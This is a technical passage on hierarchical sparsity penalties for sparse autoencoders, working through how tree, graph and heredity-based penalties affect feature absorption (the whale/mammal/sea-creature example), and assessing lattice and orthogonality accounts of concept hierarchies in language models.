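The tree penalty is no worse for the whale than plain L1, which uses no tree. Under plain L1, both parents are open to absorption, while the tree penalty largely protects one and reduces the incentive to absorb the other. Strict switches, private dictionaries and copied classifications cause more serious distortions.

A tree misses more links when more features have a second parent. If a fraction q of the child features have two parents and the rest have one, a tree can include at most 1/(1 + q) of the links. At WordNet's rate of 1.7%, that is about 98%. Shen and colleagues report that 23.55% of the features with parents in one Gemma-2-2B dictionary have a second parent, so a tree can include at most 81% of the links there.

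Neither figure accounts for how much each link matters. One missing link can affect many narrower concepts, as with "person" in WordNet, while a missing link above a rare feature has little effect.

The strength of the second parent also matters. If the sea direction is only a tenth as strong as the mammal direction, absorption is easy, but losing the sea direction entirely adds only 0.01 to the squared error. Someone who wants a good reconstruction or a map of the main concepts could reasonably accept this, but even that small error could be a serious problem for someone trying to detect every instance of the weak concept.

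Absorption rates on the first-letter test also support the tree as an approximation. Shen and colleagues measured 51.4% for a plain SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 12.7% for a Matryoshka SAE, 10.2% for HSAE and 9.2% for AG-SAE. Nearly all of the improvement came without allowing a second parent. But a word has only one first letter, and the test checks only whether that one parent still fires, so a method could score well even if it lost every other parent of the word.

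Someone who already knows that "whale" belongs under "sea creature" could add the missing link to the penalty. The whale atom would then also count in the sea-creature group, as in penalties defined on a graph. Turning off the sea-creature atom would no longer empty that group.

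## Sparsity penalties defined on a graph

In a tree, the whale atom has one parent, so the only possible rule is that this parent must be active for the whale atom to be active. If the atom has two parents, "mammal" and "sea creature", we have to choose whether both must be active or just one. Statisticians faced the same choice when fitting regression models, and they worked out what each rule allows and how to build it into a penalty.

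### Both parents or either

A regression model predicts an outcome from measured variables. Its simplest terms, the main effects, involve one variable each. An interaction is a term for the product of two variables, and it captures what they contribute only in combination. Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani (2013), in *A Lasso for Hierarchical Interactions*, give the example of two symptoms that together make a doctor confident of a diagnosis, although either one alone would be moderate evidence. With two variables the model is

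y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂

and the interaction x₁x₂ has two parents, the main effects of x₁ and x₂.

Chipman (1994), in *Bayesian Variable Selection with Related Predictors*, named two rules for when an interaction may enter the model:

- Strong heredity: only if both of its main effects are in the model.
- Weak heredity: only if at least one of them is.

In regression, the rule applies once, to the model's coefficients, but in a sparse code each input has its own support, so the rule applies to each input separately. With one child and two parents, there are eight possible supports, and the rules differ only on those that include the child.

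| Active atoms | Strong heredity | Tree with whale under mammal | Weak heredity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four combinations without whale | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Mammal, sea creature, whale | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Mammal, whale | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| Sea creature, whale | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |
| Whale alone | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Supports allowed, out of 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

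When the whale atom fully absorbs "sea creature", only the mammal and whale atoms are active. Strong heredity forbids this support, but the tree and weak heredity both allow it. Weak heredity also allows the whale atom to absorb "mammal" instead. It only rules out absorbing both parents at once, so it protects against absorption less well than a tree does.

With k parents, strong heredity allows 2ᵏ + 1 supports, a tree allows 2ᵏ + 2ᵏ⁻¹, and weak heredity allows 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1. For three parents, that is 9, 12 and 15 of the 16 possible supports. Chipman gave formulas for the number of models allowed when every pair of main effects has an interaction. By these formulas, with ten main effects and 45 interactions, strong heredity allows about 0.1% of all possible models and weak heredity allows about 5%.

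Chipman wrote each heredity rule as four probabilities that the interaction is active, given that neither parent is active, only the second, only the first, or both. Strong heredity is (0, 0, 0, p) and weak heredity is (0, p₁, p₂, p₃). In the same notation, a tree that lists only the first parent is (0, 0, p, p). The tree's assumption looks odd in this form because, once "mammal" is active, the probability that "whale" is active is the same whether or not the animal lives in the sea.

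### Which rule fits which concept

Strong heredity suits any concept whose presence implies all of its parents, such as "whale" or "educational software". An atom for the word "pool" needs weak heredity, because each use of the word involves either water or a game. Strong heredity would require both features every time, and a tree with "pool" under "water" would require the water feature even when the text is about the game.

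The same graph may need one rule for some children and the other rule for others. The synthetic test by Shen and colleagues used only strong heredity, so its results don't show how well any of the methods would handle a word like "pool".

Statisticians mostly prefer strong heredity, but their reasons don't carry over well to features. One reason is that a model shouldn't depend on where a scale's zero is. Suppose x₂ is a temperature in Celsius and the model contains x₁x₂ but not x₁. Then x₁ has no effect at exactly 0°C, which is an arbitrary temperature. Converting to Fahrenheit moves the zero and introduces an x₁ term. Chipman points out that models with strong heredity keep the same terms after such conversions, while models with weak heredity may not. But a feature's zero isn't arbitrary, because it means the concept is absent.

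Bien and colleagues also argue that strong heredity reduces the number of variables someone has to measure. They used fatty acid measurements to predict whether olive oils came from one Italian region. With five nonzero terms, their hierarchical model needed four measurements on average, and a model without the restriction needed six. An SAE computes all its strengths from the same activation, so strong heredity wouldn't reduce the measurements it needs, and the choice between the rules has to depend on what the concepts mean.

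Even a concept that fits strong heredity can have exceptions, such as the whale in an aquarium. Chipman allows for exceptions by replacing the zeros in the four probabilities with a small number, so that strong evidence can outweigh the rule. Exceptions also occur in regression. Some relations in atmospheric science have the form y = A·exp(BC), and taking logarithms gives log y = log A + BC, which has an interaction between B and C but no main effect for either.

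*Hierarchical sparsity priors for regression models* (Griffin and Brown, 2014) makes the whole rule gradual. Every coefficient has a scale, which sets how far from zero it is likely to be. For strong heredity, an interaction's scale is proportional to the product of its parents' scales, and for weak heredity it is proportional to their average. If the parents have scales of 1 and 0.01, the product is 0.01 and the average is 0.505. The product therefore makes a large interaction unlikely without forbidding it. Applied to features, the product rule would also discourage soft absorption, because a barely active parent would no longer be enough to support a strong child.

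### Changing the switch in a Tree SAE

Cao and colleagues write Tree SAE's switch as an indicator, equal to 1 or 0. For a whale atom under "mammal", the final strength f* is

f*(whale) = f(whale) · 1[f*(mammal) > 0]

Strong heredity needs a second indicator:

f*(whale) = f(whale) · 1[f*(mammal) > 0] · 1[f*(sea creature) > 0]

Weak heredity needs only one, applied to the sum, since strengths can't be negative:

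f*(whale) = f(whale) · 1[f*(mammal) + f*(sea creature) > 0]

AG-SAE uses the same product of indicators as strong heredity when it tests how well a set of parents covers a child.

The switch for strong heredity would probably worsen Tree SAE's problem with dead atoms. Early in training, an atom may be only weakly related to its assigned parents. If one parent is active on 4% of inputs and the other is independently active on 2%, both are active on only 0.08% of inputs, while at least one is active on 5.92%. A child under strong heredity would then have about 1/74 as many inputs to learn from as a child under weak heredity.

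Neither switch prevents soft absorption, but a stricter condition used by Bien and colleagues would prevent much of it. For every variable, the sizes of all its interactions must add up to no more than the size of its main effect. If the same condition were applied to features, the strengths of a parent's children could add up to no more than the parent's own strength, so a sea-creature atom at 0.01 would limit the whale atom to at most 0.01.

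In regression this condition isn't convex, because coefficients can be negative, so Bien and colleagues had to relax it. It is convex for an SAE, whose strengths are never negative. But it also rules out some correct codes, such as the unabsorbed code for an activation whose whale-specific part is stronger than either parent.

### Two penalties for a known graph

A switch acts on strengths the encoder has already computed, whereas a penalty can influence which code the method selects. Yan and Bien (2015), in *Hierarchical Sparse Modeling*, compared two convex penalties for a DAG known in advance.

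The group lasso is the penalty that Jenatton and colleagues used for trees, a weighted sum of the lengths of groups of strengths. Each atom still has a group that contains it and all its descendants. With both parents listed, the whale atom belongs to three groups:

- mammal and whale
- sea creature and whale
- whale alone

The group lasso turns off whole groups, so the inactive atoms form a union of groups. Here the possible unions are the empty set, {whale}, {mammal, whale}, {sea creature, whale}, and all three atoms. The sets of atoms left active are exactly the five supports that strong heredity allows.

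The latent overlapping group lasso works in the opposite direction, by turning groups on. Obozinski, Jacob and Vert (2011), in *Group Lasso with Overlaps*, define it by splitting the code f into one piece per group. A piece may be nonzero only inside its own group, and the pieces must add up to f. The penalty is the smallest total that any such split can achieve:

Ω(f) = minimum of w₁‖v₁‖ + w₂‖v₂‖ + … + wₘ‖vₘ‖, where v₁ + v₂ + … + vₘ = f

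A piece is usually either zero or nonzero throughout its group, so the active atoms form a union of groups. Each atom's group now contains the atom and all its ancestors, so the groups are mammal alone, sea creature alone, and all three atoms together. Their unions are again the five supports that strong heredity allows. Yan and Bien show that the two penalties favour the same supports on any DAG.

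The ordinary group lasso cannot produce weak heredity with any choice of groups. With this penalty, if two sets of atoms can each be inactive, their union can be too, so the atoms shared by any two possible supports must also form a possible support. Weak heredity allows mammal with whale and sea creature with whale, but it doesn't allow whale, the only atom they share, to be active alone.

The latent penalty can produce weak heredity if each group is a single path down from a top-level atom. The groups are then {mammal}, {sea creature}, {mammal, whale} and {sea creature, whale}. Their unions are the seven supports that weak heredity allows, which is every support except the whale atom by itself.

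Bien and colleagues reached weak heredity by a similar route. Their strong version stores each interaction twice, once with each parent, and requires the two copies to be equal. A nonzero interaction therefore counts toward both parents' limits. The weak version drops the equality requirement, so one copy can be nonzero while the other is zero. They compare this to the latent group lasso, which can also work by duplicating variables. H-SAE has the same structure if it learns a separate whale atom under each parent. Each copy needs only its own parent, so "whale" can appear when either parent is active.

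The group lasso extends to classifications that cross. In *Convex Modeling of Interactions with Strong Heredity*, Haris, Witten and Simon (2018) arrange interactions in a table and penalize every row and every column as a group, along with each interaction separately. For ten lines of descent and eight habitats, each row would hold one line of descent with its eight combinations, and each column would hold one habitat with its ten combinations. The 18 broad atoms would each appear once, and each of the 80 combined atoms would have both of its parents. The tree in the earlier example needed ten copies of "sea creature" to cover the same combinations.

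### The whale with both parents listed

In the earlier whale example, a whale produces the activation m + s + c·w. With the whale atom only under "mammal" in the tree, absorbing "sea creature" into it lowered the penalty whenever c was above 1/2. Adding the missing link puts the whale atom in the sea-creature group too, which changes that group's penalty. With Euclidean lengths and weights of 1, the penalties are as follows.

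| Code | Mammal group | Sea-creature group | Whale group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unabsorbed | √(1 + c²) | √(1 + c²) | c | 2√(1 + c²) + c |
| Sea-absorbed | √(2 + c²) | √(1 + c²) | √(1 + c²) | 2√(1 + c²) + √(2 + c²) |

Sea absorption turns off the sea-creature atom and strengthens the whale atom just enough to keep the length of their shared group unchanged. The other two groups get longer, so the penalty rises by √(2 + c²) − c, which is positive for every c. By symmetry, mammal absorption raises the penalty by the same amount.

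This result holds for any positive weights, since no group gets shorter, and it holds even if the parents differ in strength. Unlike with the tree, choosing the weights doesn't require knowing c. But the result depends on the angle between s and w. If the whale-specific direction points partly away from the sea direction, combining them gives a shorter vector, and at c = 1 absorption lowers the penalty once their cosine similarity falls below about −0.34.

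The latent penalty favours the same supports but protects the parents less. The next table compares the totals at c = 1, with each latent group weighted by the square root of its size, as in Yan and Bien. The weights differ between columns, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Code for a whale | Tree, whale under mammal | Graph, group lasso | Graph, latent penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
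| Unabsorbed | 3.41 | 3.83 | 3.00 |
| Sea-absorbed | 3.15 | 4.56 | 3.00 |
| Mammal-absorbed | 3.83 | 4.56 | 3.00 |
| Both parents absorbed | 3.46 | 5.20 | 3.00 |
| Best partial absorption | 2.99 | 3.66 | 2.45 |

The split that minimizes the latent penalty puts each of the first four codes entirely in the group with all three atoms. These codes all have length √3, so full absorption does not change the penalty.

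Partial absorption still lowers all three penalties. With the group lasso on the graph, the best whale atom absorbs 24% of each parent's direction, so both parents fire at 0.76 on a whale, compared with 0.68 and 0.34 under the tree. With the latent penalty, both parents fire at 0.5. The group lasso variant that uses each group's largest strength does better, because any absorption raises its penalty at c = 1.

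Much of this advantage disappears in a model that also has to reconstruct activations from its broad atoms alone, as Tree SAE and Matryoshka SAEs do. Adding that reconstruction error to the loss, with λ = 0.1 and c = 1, cuts the best absorption under the group lasso from 24% to about 3% for each parent. With the tree, it was already down to about 3% for "mammal" and 5% for "sea creature", so the graph only removes the small imbalance that nested reconstruction leaves between the parents.

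### More groups mean more shrinkage

The extra link also shrinks the whale atom further, because each group the atom belongs to shrinks it. It is in one group under plain L1, two under the tree, and three with the extra link. The table shows the strengths each penalty leaves when the evidence for mammal, sea creature and whale is 3, 3 and 5. Every threshold is 1 except that of the latent group of three atoms, which is √3.

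| Penalty | Mammal | Sea creature | Whale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain L1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Tree, whale under mammal | 2.4 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Graph, group lasso | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.53 |
| Graph, latent penalty | 2.21 | 2.21 | 3.68 |

The group lasso cuts the whale atom's strength roughly in half. The latent penalty reduces it by about a quarter.

Yan and Bien proved how this builds up along a chain in which each node is the only parent of the next. They assumed that the true values are 1 down to some depth and 0 below it, with random noise added. Let y be the noisy values. With high probability, if λ is large enough for the noise level, the group lasso's estimate h steps below node d is at most

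(|y at d + h| / |y at d|) · exp(−λh/R)

times its estimate at d. Here R is the square root of the sum of the squared values of y from just below d to the last node whose true value is 1. Suppose there is no noise, the first 26 nodes have value 1, and λ is 0.5. The node 20 steps below the top then keeps at most exp(−2), or about 14%, of the strength of the top node, although both started equal. For the latent penalty, within a certain range of λ, the corresponding ratio stays above a fixed fraction at any depth.

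Their simulations on a chain of 50 nodes showed the same difference. In one, the input was 1 for the upper half of the chain and 0.5 for the lower half. The group lasso turned this single step into a steep downward slope, while the latent penalty kept the relative sizes.

Feature graphs are much shallower than that. The longest chain Shen and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B has nine levels. But in a graph, the number of groups an atom belongs to depends on how many ancestors it has, which can grow much faster than its depth. If a graph includes every combination of four attributes, the concept with all four is only four levels deep but has 14 ancestors, so its atom belongs to 15 groups.

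Giving deeper atoms smaller weights within each group reduces the problem but makes the penalty harder to compute. Strong shrinkage isn't always a disadvantage. Yan and Bien estimated covariances among 500 ordered variables from samples of 50 observations. The true covariances were zero beyond a certain distance. When they declined steadily with distance, the group lasso had the lowest error throughout. When they declined in steps, the group lasso was slightly better if only nearby variables were related and worse if the relations extended further. The group lasso therefore suits concepts whose specific features really are weak or rare.

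It is hard to reduce the shrinkage without also weakening the protection against absorption. The group lasso discourages absorption because it counts the whale atom's strength in all three groups, so anything the whale atom takes over from its parents is penalized heavily. The latent penalty can count that strength only once, so it shrinks the whale atom less but also does little to stop absorption.

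### Why the calculation takes longer

With overlapping groups, the single proximal pass that works for a tree is no longer exact. In the example with strengths of 3, 3 and 5, it gave the two parents unequal strengths.

Repeating the pass fixes this if the algorithm stores what it subtracted for each group. Before it revisits a group, it adds that amount back and calculates a new one. A second pass gives 2.324 for mammal, 2.323 for sea creature and 2.527 for whale, within 0.001 of the exact answer. Each pass takes time proportional to the total size of all the groups, but the number of passes now depends on the graph and the accuracy required.

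The bookkeeping is needed because the groups overlap. Haris and colleagues point out that an earlier method for interactions updated blocks of coefficients directly, one at a time. With overlapping groups, such a method may stop before it reaches the best solution.

There are three main alternatives to repeated passes:

- Network flow. This works for the group lasso that uses each group's largest strength. According to Zhang, Liu and Davanloo Tajbakhsh (2020), in *A first-order optimization algorithm for statistical learning with hierarchical sparsity structure*, Mairal and colleagues showed that the proximal step is then equivalent to finding the cheapest flow through a network. The time it takes grows polynomially with the size of the problem.
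- Paths. Yan and Bien found an exact method for the latent penalty on a single chain. For other graphs, they divide the graph into chains and cycle through them until the answer settles. This helped most when the chains were long and least on a tree with only two levels, which is also the depth of the whale example.
- Splitting. Zhang and colleagues give each group in the latent penalty its own copy of its strengths, solve all the groups in parallel, and then pull the copies into agreement. The remaining error shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step, but convergence can be slower on deep graphs than on wide ones.

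A naive version of the splitting method inverts a matrix with one row for every copy, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of copies. The graph with ten lines of descent, eight habitats and all 80 combinations has 98 atoms, but its groups contain 258 entries in total, each with its own copy, so the inversion takes about 17 million operations. Zhang and colleagues avoid the inversion by working with the average of the copies.

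An SAE can avoid the proximal step because its encoder produces the code directly. Training needs only the penalty's value and gradient, which take a single pass over the groups to compute, even when the groups overlap. The exact zeros then come from the encoder, so the penalty can encourage strong heredity, but guaranteeing it would also need a switch.

### If the second parent is wrong

All these calculations assume that the graph is correct. Suppose someone lists "fish" as another parent of "whale". Under strong heredity, the whale atom could then fire only if the fish atom fired too. The group lasso doesn't require this, but the false link adds a fourth group to the whale's penalty. At c = 1, the penalty on the unabsorbed code rises from 3.83 to 4.83, so the whale atom shrinks further.

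The link also reduces the penalty for activating the fish atom on whales. Firing the fish atom at strength 0.1 would normally add 0.1 to the penalty, but it adds only about 0.005 when the active whale atom is in the same group. The fish atom is then likely to fire faintly on whales whenever its direction overlaps a little with what the other atoms leave unexplained, and this joint activity would seem to confirm the link.

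Under weak heredity, a false parent loosens the rule instead of tightening it. The whale atom could fire with the fish atom as its only active parent, but nothing would force the fish atom to fire on real whales.

Some mistaken links are harmless under strong heredity. If "whale" is under "mammal" and "mammal" is under "animal", adding a direct link from "whale" to "animal" changes nothing, because the animal group already includes the whale atom. Under weak heredity, the same link matters, because the whale atom could then fire when the animal atom is active but the mammal atom is not.

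Omitting a true parent therefore has a different effect from adding a false one. If the tree omits "sea creature" as a parent of "whale", the sparsity penalty favours absorbing it, but a method can still learn the correct code if the data supports it strongly enough. Including "sea creature" removes that bias. Adding "fish" as a parent under strong heredity builds in the assumption that every whale is a fish, and with a strict switch no amount of data can correct it.

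## Deriving the hierarchy from attributes

Graph penalties and switches need someone to supply the graph. The alternative is to derive the hierarchy from attributes. Attributes such as "suckles its young" and "lives in the sea" become directions in activation space, and a concept is the region where all its attributes hold. One concept is above another in the hierarchy if its region contains the other's.

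### Concepts as regions

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) proposes that language models already organize concepts this way. Every attribute has a direction d and a threshold τ, and an object with vector v has the attribute if v · d ≥ τ. The vectors that satisfy this condition form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A concept with several attributes occupies the intersection of their half-spaces.

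If "mammal" is the half-space for suckling and "sea creature" is the half-space for living in the sea, then "marine mammal" is their overlap. The overlap lies inside both half-spaces, so "marine mammal" has two parents without anyone listing them. Adding a blowhole attribute narrows the overlap to a smaller region for "whale".

Half-spaces are hard to arrange in a tree because two of them are nested or disjoint only if their boundaries are parallel. Otherwise they cross, even if the attributes they represent are nested or disjoint among real objects. For example, every animal with feathers has a backbone, but the feather half-space lies inside the backbone half-space only if the two directions are the same. Such implications therefore have to be derived from where the objects lie, not from the half-spaces alone.

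Regions of this kind can't represent every concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* proves that a finite set of half-spaces can separate a concept only if no outside object falls within the smallest convex region containing the concept's members. For example, if whale vectors lay between those of tuna and sharks, no set of attributes could pick out all fish without including whales.

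Xiong also allows for uncertain membership, by setting the probability that an object has an attribute to

σ(α(v · d − τ))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α sets how sharp the boundary is. Counting the attribute as present when this probability reaches some cutoff gives a yes-or-no table of objects and attributes. Xiong's main theorem is that the concepts of this table form a lattice.

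But every yes-or-no table has a concept lattice, by Wille's Basic Theorem. In the proof, Xiong calls the remaining step "a standard FCA result" (FCA is formal concept analysis). Random vectors and random directions would also produce a lattice, so the theorem shows nothing specific to language models. The claim about language models is that the table matches the real attributes of things and the resulting order matches real categories, which only experiments can support.

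### A score for inclusion

Strict regions are fragile when a concept has several attributes. Suppose each test detects its attribute in 84% of the animals that have it, about the average recall Xiong reports for one model on animals. If the errors are independent, only about half of the animals with four given attributes will pass all four tests.

Xiong therefore compares concepts with a softer score. A concept's profile π lists its average projection onto each attribute direction, scaled so that the whole profile has length one. The degree to which concept A falls within concept B is

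Inclusion(A in B) = Σ φ(π_B) · σ(π_A) / Σ φ(π_B)

where the sums run over the attributes and φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ). The factor φ gives more weight to the attributes that are strong in B, and σ measures how well A satisfies them.

The scores below are for a made-up example with two attributes, suckling and living in the sea. The profiles are (1, 0) for mammal, (0, 1) for sea creature, (0.71, 0.71) for whale and (−0.71, 0.71) for tuna.

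| Inclusion | Score |
|---|---|
| Whale in mammal | 0.67 |
| Whale in sea creature | 0.67 |
| Mammal in whale | 0.62 |
| Sea creature in mammal | 0.58 |
| Tuna in mammal | 0.45 |

The whale falls equally within both parents, as it should, but the correct inclusion of whale in mammal scores only 0.05 more than the reverse. The scores also get closer together as attributes are added, because every profile has length one. With 100 equally strong attributes, each entry is 0.1, and even the inclusion of a concept in itself scores only 0.525. The score can rank pairs of concepts, but it isn't a probability of inclusion.

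### Results on five parts of WordNet

Xiong tested the hypothesis on animals, plants, foods, events and cognition, using WordNet's entries as the objects. WordNet doesn't list attributes, so GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, chose them and labelled which objects had each one. Each object's vector was the studied model's last hidden state, averaged over the tokens of its name and over its synonyms. Xiong then used the labels to find the direction that best separated the objects with an attribute from those without it, and set the threshold halfway between the two groups' average projections onto that direction.

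The first test measured how well these half-spaces recovered GPT-4o's labels, and the second measured how well the inclusion score recovered WordNet's links. The table gives F1 scores in percent for LLaMA-3.1-8B, with scores in brackets for a simpler baseline that uses average embeddings. Random directions scored between 45 and 50 on the first test and between 33 and 50 on the second.

| Domain | Objects | Attributes | Recovering attributes | Recovering the order |
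|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7,342 | 100 | 82.5 (63.7) | 77.1 (66.7) |
| Plants | 7,704 | 145 | 82.4 (63.3) | 70.4 (63.8) |
| Foods | 2,506 | 184 | 80.1 (68.1) | 75.4 (55.7) |
| Events | 1,009 | 60 | 71.5 (63.9) | 68.3 (59.1) |
| Cognition | 2,802 | 107 | 75.0 (68.4) | 69.6 (56.8) |

Gemma-7B had similar results. Mistral-7B was close on attributes but worse on the order, and on plants its half-spaces scored below the simple baseline (57.1 against 60.5). Larger LLaMA models improved modestly on animals, plants and foods and much more on events and cognition.

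The attribute result is good evidence that a direction and a threshold capture much of what GPT-4o would answer about an object, but weaker evidence about the attributes themselves. Both models learned from large collections of text, so a mistake they share would count as a success.

The order result is more independent because people made WordNet's links, but it depends on choosing attributes that every member of a category shares. Xiong's example defines "bird" by flying, having feathers and laying eggs, and a strict rule requiring all three would exclude penguins, which can't fly. One advantage of the soft score over strict regions is that it tolerates such exceptions.

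Xiong doesn't report separate results for concepts with several parents, which is the main gap for multiple inheritance. The datasets seem to contain some of these concepts. Xiong counts 7,473 hypernyms for the 7,342 animals, and a tree of that size has only 7,341 links. If these hypernyms are all links within the domain, at least 132 are extra. With so few, a method could miss every extra parent and its F1 score would barely change.

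### Combining two concepts

In a lattice, the meet of two concepts is their closest common specialization, and the join is their closest common generalization. Xiong gives "bird of prey" as the meet of "bird" and "predator". Anything in the meet has to satisfy both concepts, so it needs all the attributes of each. Xiong therefore defines the meet using the union of the two attribute sets.

The formula for profiles doesn't match this definition. For each attribute, it takes the smaller of the two values to get the meet and the larger to get the join. Suppose "bird" has only the attribute "flies" and "predator" has only "hunts". Their yes-or-no profiles are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The minimum is (0, 0), which has neither attribute, and the maximum is (1, 1), which has both. To match the definition, the formula should use the maximum for the meet and the minimum for the join.

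Taking the minimum would be right if the profiles listed objects instead of attributes, because an object belongs to the meet only if it belongs to both concepts. This may be why the two rules were swapped. Correcting them wouldn't be enough, because the score used to compare candidates with the result can be unaffected by the choice of rule. For "mammal" and "sea creature" in the earlier example, the minimum gives the two attributes equal values, and so does the maximum. The score then ranks candidates by how strongly they show the two attributes on average, so "whale" comes first under either rule, even when the right answer is "animal".

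Xiong's method was tested on 200 pairs of concepts per domain and ranked the correct meets and joins higher than both baselines did. But each pair had to share a descendant, and in a tree, two concepts that share a descendant are always nested. WordNet is nearly a tree, so most of the pairs were probably nested, like "dog" and "mammal". The meet of a nested pair is the narrower concept, so finding it doesn't require the model to represent concepts that overlap without one containing the other.

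The printed examples also look more like similarity than intersection. The top terms for the meet of "carrot" and "parsnip" include "radish", "beet" and "turnip", none of which is both a carrot and a parsnip. The joins are more convincing. The terms for the join of "dog" and "wolf" include "predator", "animal" and "canine", although they also include "pet".

### Does the geometry of parents require a tree?

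Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, found a geometric rule for hierarchies that might seem to favour trees. They studied the last step of a language model, which compares a vector for the text so far with a vector for each possible next token. Adding a vector for "animal" to the text's vector should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between dogs and other animals. When they tested this on Gemma-2B, adding a plant-to-animal vector shifted the balance between plant and animal words by 5.13 logits on average, but the balance between mammals and reptiles by only −0.06.

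The difference between the dog vector and the animal vector is what separates dogs from other animals. If moving along the animal vector has no effect on that choice, the two must be orthogonal:

(dog − animal) · animal = 0

Park and colleagues proved that this holds for any child and parent, provided both have exact vector representations and one measures angles with a suitable inner product.

The rule allows a second parent. Let m, s and w be the mammal, sea-creature and whale-specific directions from the earlier example, all perpendicular, so that the whale vector is m + s + w. Then:

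- (whale − mammal) · mammal = (s + w) · m = 0
- (whale − sea creature) · sea creature = (m + w) · s = 0

This sum fails if m and s aren't perpendicular, because the first product is then s · m, which isn't zero. Mammals and sea creatures are both animals, so their vectors should share an animal part a and have the form a + m₁ and a + s₁. Adding these two vectors would include a twice, whereas a + m₁ + s₁ + w includes it once and passes the test for both parents if its four parts are mutually perpendicular.

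*Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) writes the rule in general form, as one linear equation for each ancestor. It uses the equations to construct a tree, but a second parent only adds another equation. Some whale vector satisfies all the equations as long as the ancestors' vectors are linearly independent. This kind of orthogonality in a model is therefore compatible with a tree, but it isn't evidence for one.

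### How strong is the evidence for orthogonality?

Park and colleagues tested the rule on 593 noun entries and 364 verb entries from WordNet, using Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B. As predicted, the cosine similarity between the parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to zero. They noted that WordNet is "not a perfect tree" and used only one parent for each child, so the rule remains untested for second parents.

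An early critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, reported that the same orthogonality appears "practically everywhere", including where it shouldn't. Park agreed that the first version of the criticized paper lacked baselines, and the later version added two.

One baseline replaces the true parent with a random concept r, and the cosine similarity is then far from zero. This rules out the idea that everything is orthogonal in a space with so many dimensions, but the test is easy to pass. If the child c and r are unrelated vectors of equal length, they are nearly perpendicular, and the −r term alone gives c − r a cosine similarity of about −0.71 with r. The baseline shows that children share something with their parents, which is weaker than the exact rule.

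The other baseline shuffles the token vectors so that the concepts become meaningless. The cosine similarity still stays near zero, because the words used to estimate a child's vector are a subset of those used for its parent. Park and colleagues removed this effect by estimating each vector from its own random 70% of the words. The similarity then stayed near zero for the real concepts but moved to around −0.2 for the shuffled ones. Anyone who checks second parents will need the same precaution, because a child's words are a subset of every parent's.

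The result also depends on measuring angles after whitening, a rescaling that gives the token vectors equal variance in every direction. It fails with ordinary angles, and this whitening works only for the final layer. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports a similar pattern across layers, with an average cosine similarity of 0.72 between child and parent and about 0 between the parent and the child's difference from it. A child with a similarity of 0.72 to one parent could still have a similarity of up to 0.69 to a second parent perpendicular to the first.

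The same study found that siblings' differences from their parent point partly away from each other, with a cosine similarity of about −0.30. The angle between these differences may be a better clue to crossing than the parent test. The differences should point apart for siblings that exclude each other, such as mammals and birds. Mammals and sea creatures, which cross, differ from "animal" in the example above by m₁ and s₁, which are perpendicular.

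The origin of the geometry is also somewhat uncertain. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives a similar coarse-to-fine arrangement from how often words appear near each other, without requiring exactly orthogonal concept directions. Its tests use symmetric subtrees of WordNet, which again leave out concepts with two parents.

Mathematics is a stricter test because its definitions settle which concept includes which. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, built vectors for 97 mathematical structures by averaging a model's activations on texts about each one and subtracting the overall average. Distances between the vectors reflected distances in the graph of definitions, but the vectors didn't show which of two concepts included the other. Ancestors scored higher than equally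 distant unrelated structures 49% to 55% of the time, where 50% is chance. The orthogonality rule also failed for these concepts with Park and colleagues' estimator.

The models did represent the missing information. Gangloff trained a classifier on statements such as "x is an abelian group" and tested it on structures it hadn't seen. It separated true statements from near misses, such as the same statement about a non-abelian group, with an AUC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of about 0.85 in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 in a 32-billion-parameter one. A direction built from questions about which objects belong to a structure also worked (AUC 0.82 to 0.89). This supports Xiong's choice to learn directions from labelled objects, since vectors for whole topics can lose the order even when the model represents it.

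### Too many concepts

If no hierarchy is imposed, the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the size of the table. Suppose a table has n objects and n attributes, and each object lacks exactly one attribute, a different one for each object. For any set of attributes B, the objects with all of B are those whose missing attribute is outside B, and the attributes they share are exactly B. Every set of attributes therefore defines its own concept, so there are 2ⁿ concepts.

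Real tables have far fewer concepts. If no object has more than k attributes, the attributes that define a concept with at least one member must be a subset of that member's attributes, so n objects allow at most n · 2ᵏ such concepts. For 7,342 animals with up to ten attributes each, the limit is about 7.5 million. In an SAE with 40 active atoms per token, a single token could belong to up to 2⁴⁰ concepts, or about 1.1 trillion.

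A stricter cutoff for membership doesn't necessarily reduce the number of concepts. A table in which every object has every attribute has only one concept, but removing n entries from it can produce the 2ⁿ concepts above.

Most of these concepts would have no name or use. *A Geometric View* gives the example of a neuron that is active on both tigers and cars, which therefore form a concept in the lattice. One could keep only the concepts with many members, but the table doesn't determine how many is enough, and a rare concept may matter more. Selecting concepts by size is also a prior, though it doesn't limit how many parents a concept can have.

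### When the attributes come from a sparse autoencoder

Xiong's method needs a label for every object and attribute. SAE atoms could replace the labelled attributes. *A Geometric View* builds its lattice this way, treating inputs as objects and active atoms as their attributes. It cautions that the resulting hierarchy reflects what the SAE learned and may not match human categories.

Absorption can change that hierarchy. Suppose a flat dictionary, trained with an ordinary sparsity penalty, has absorbed "sea creature" into its whale atom.

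| Input | Mammal atom | Sea-creature atom | Whale atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | active | silent | silent |
| Tuna | silent | active | silent |
| Whale | active | silent | active |

The derived order puts "whale" under "mammal" only, so "mammal" and "sea creature" no longer share a member. The categories then form a forest, although nobody imposed one. A hierarchy derived from sparse codes can therefore look like a tree because absorption has hidden the crossings.

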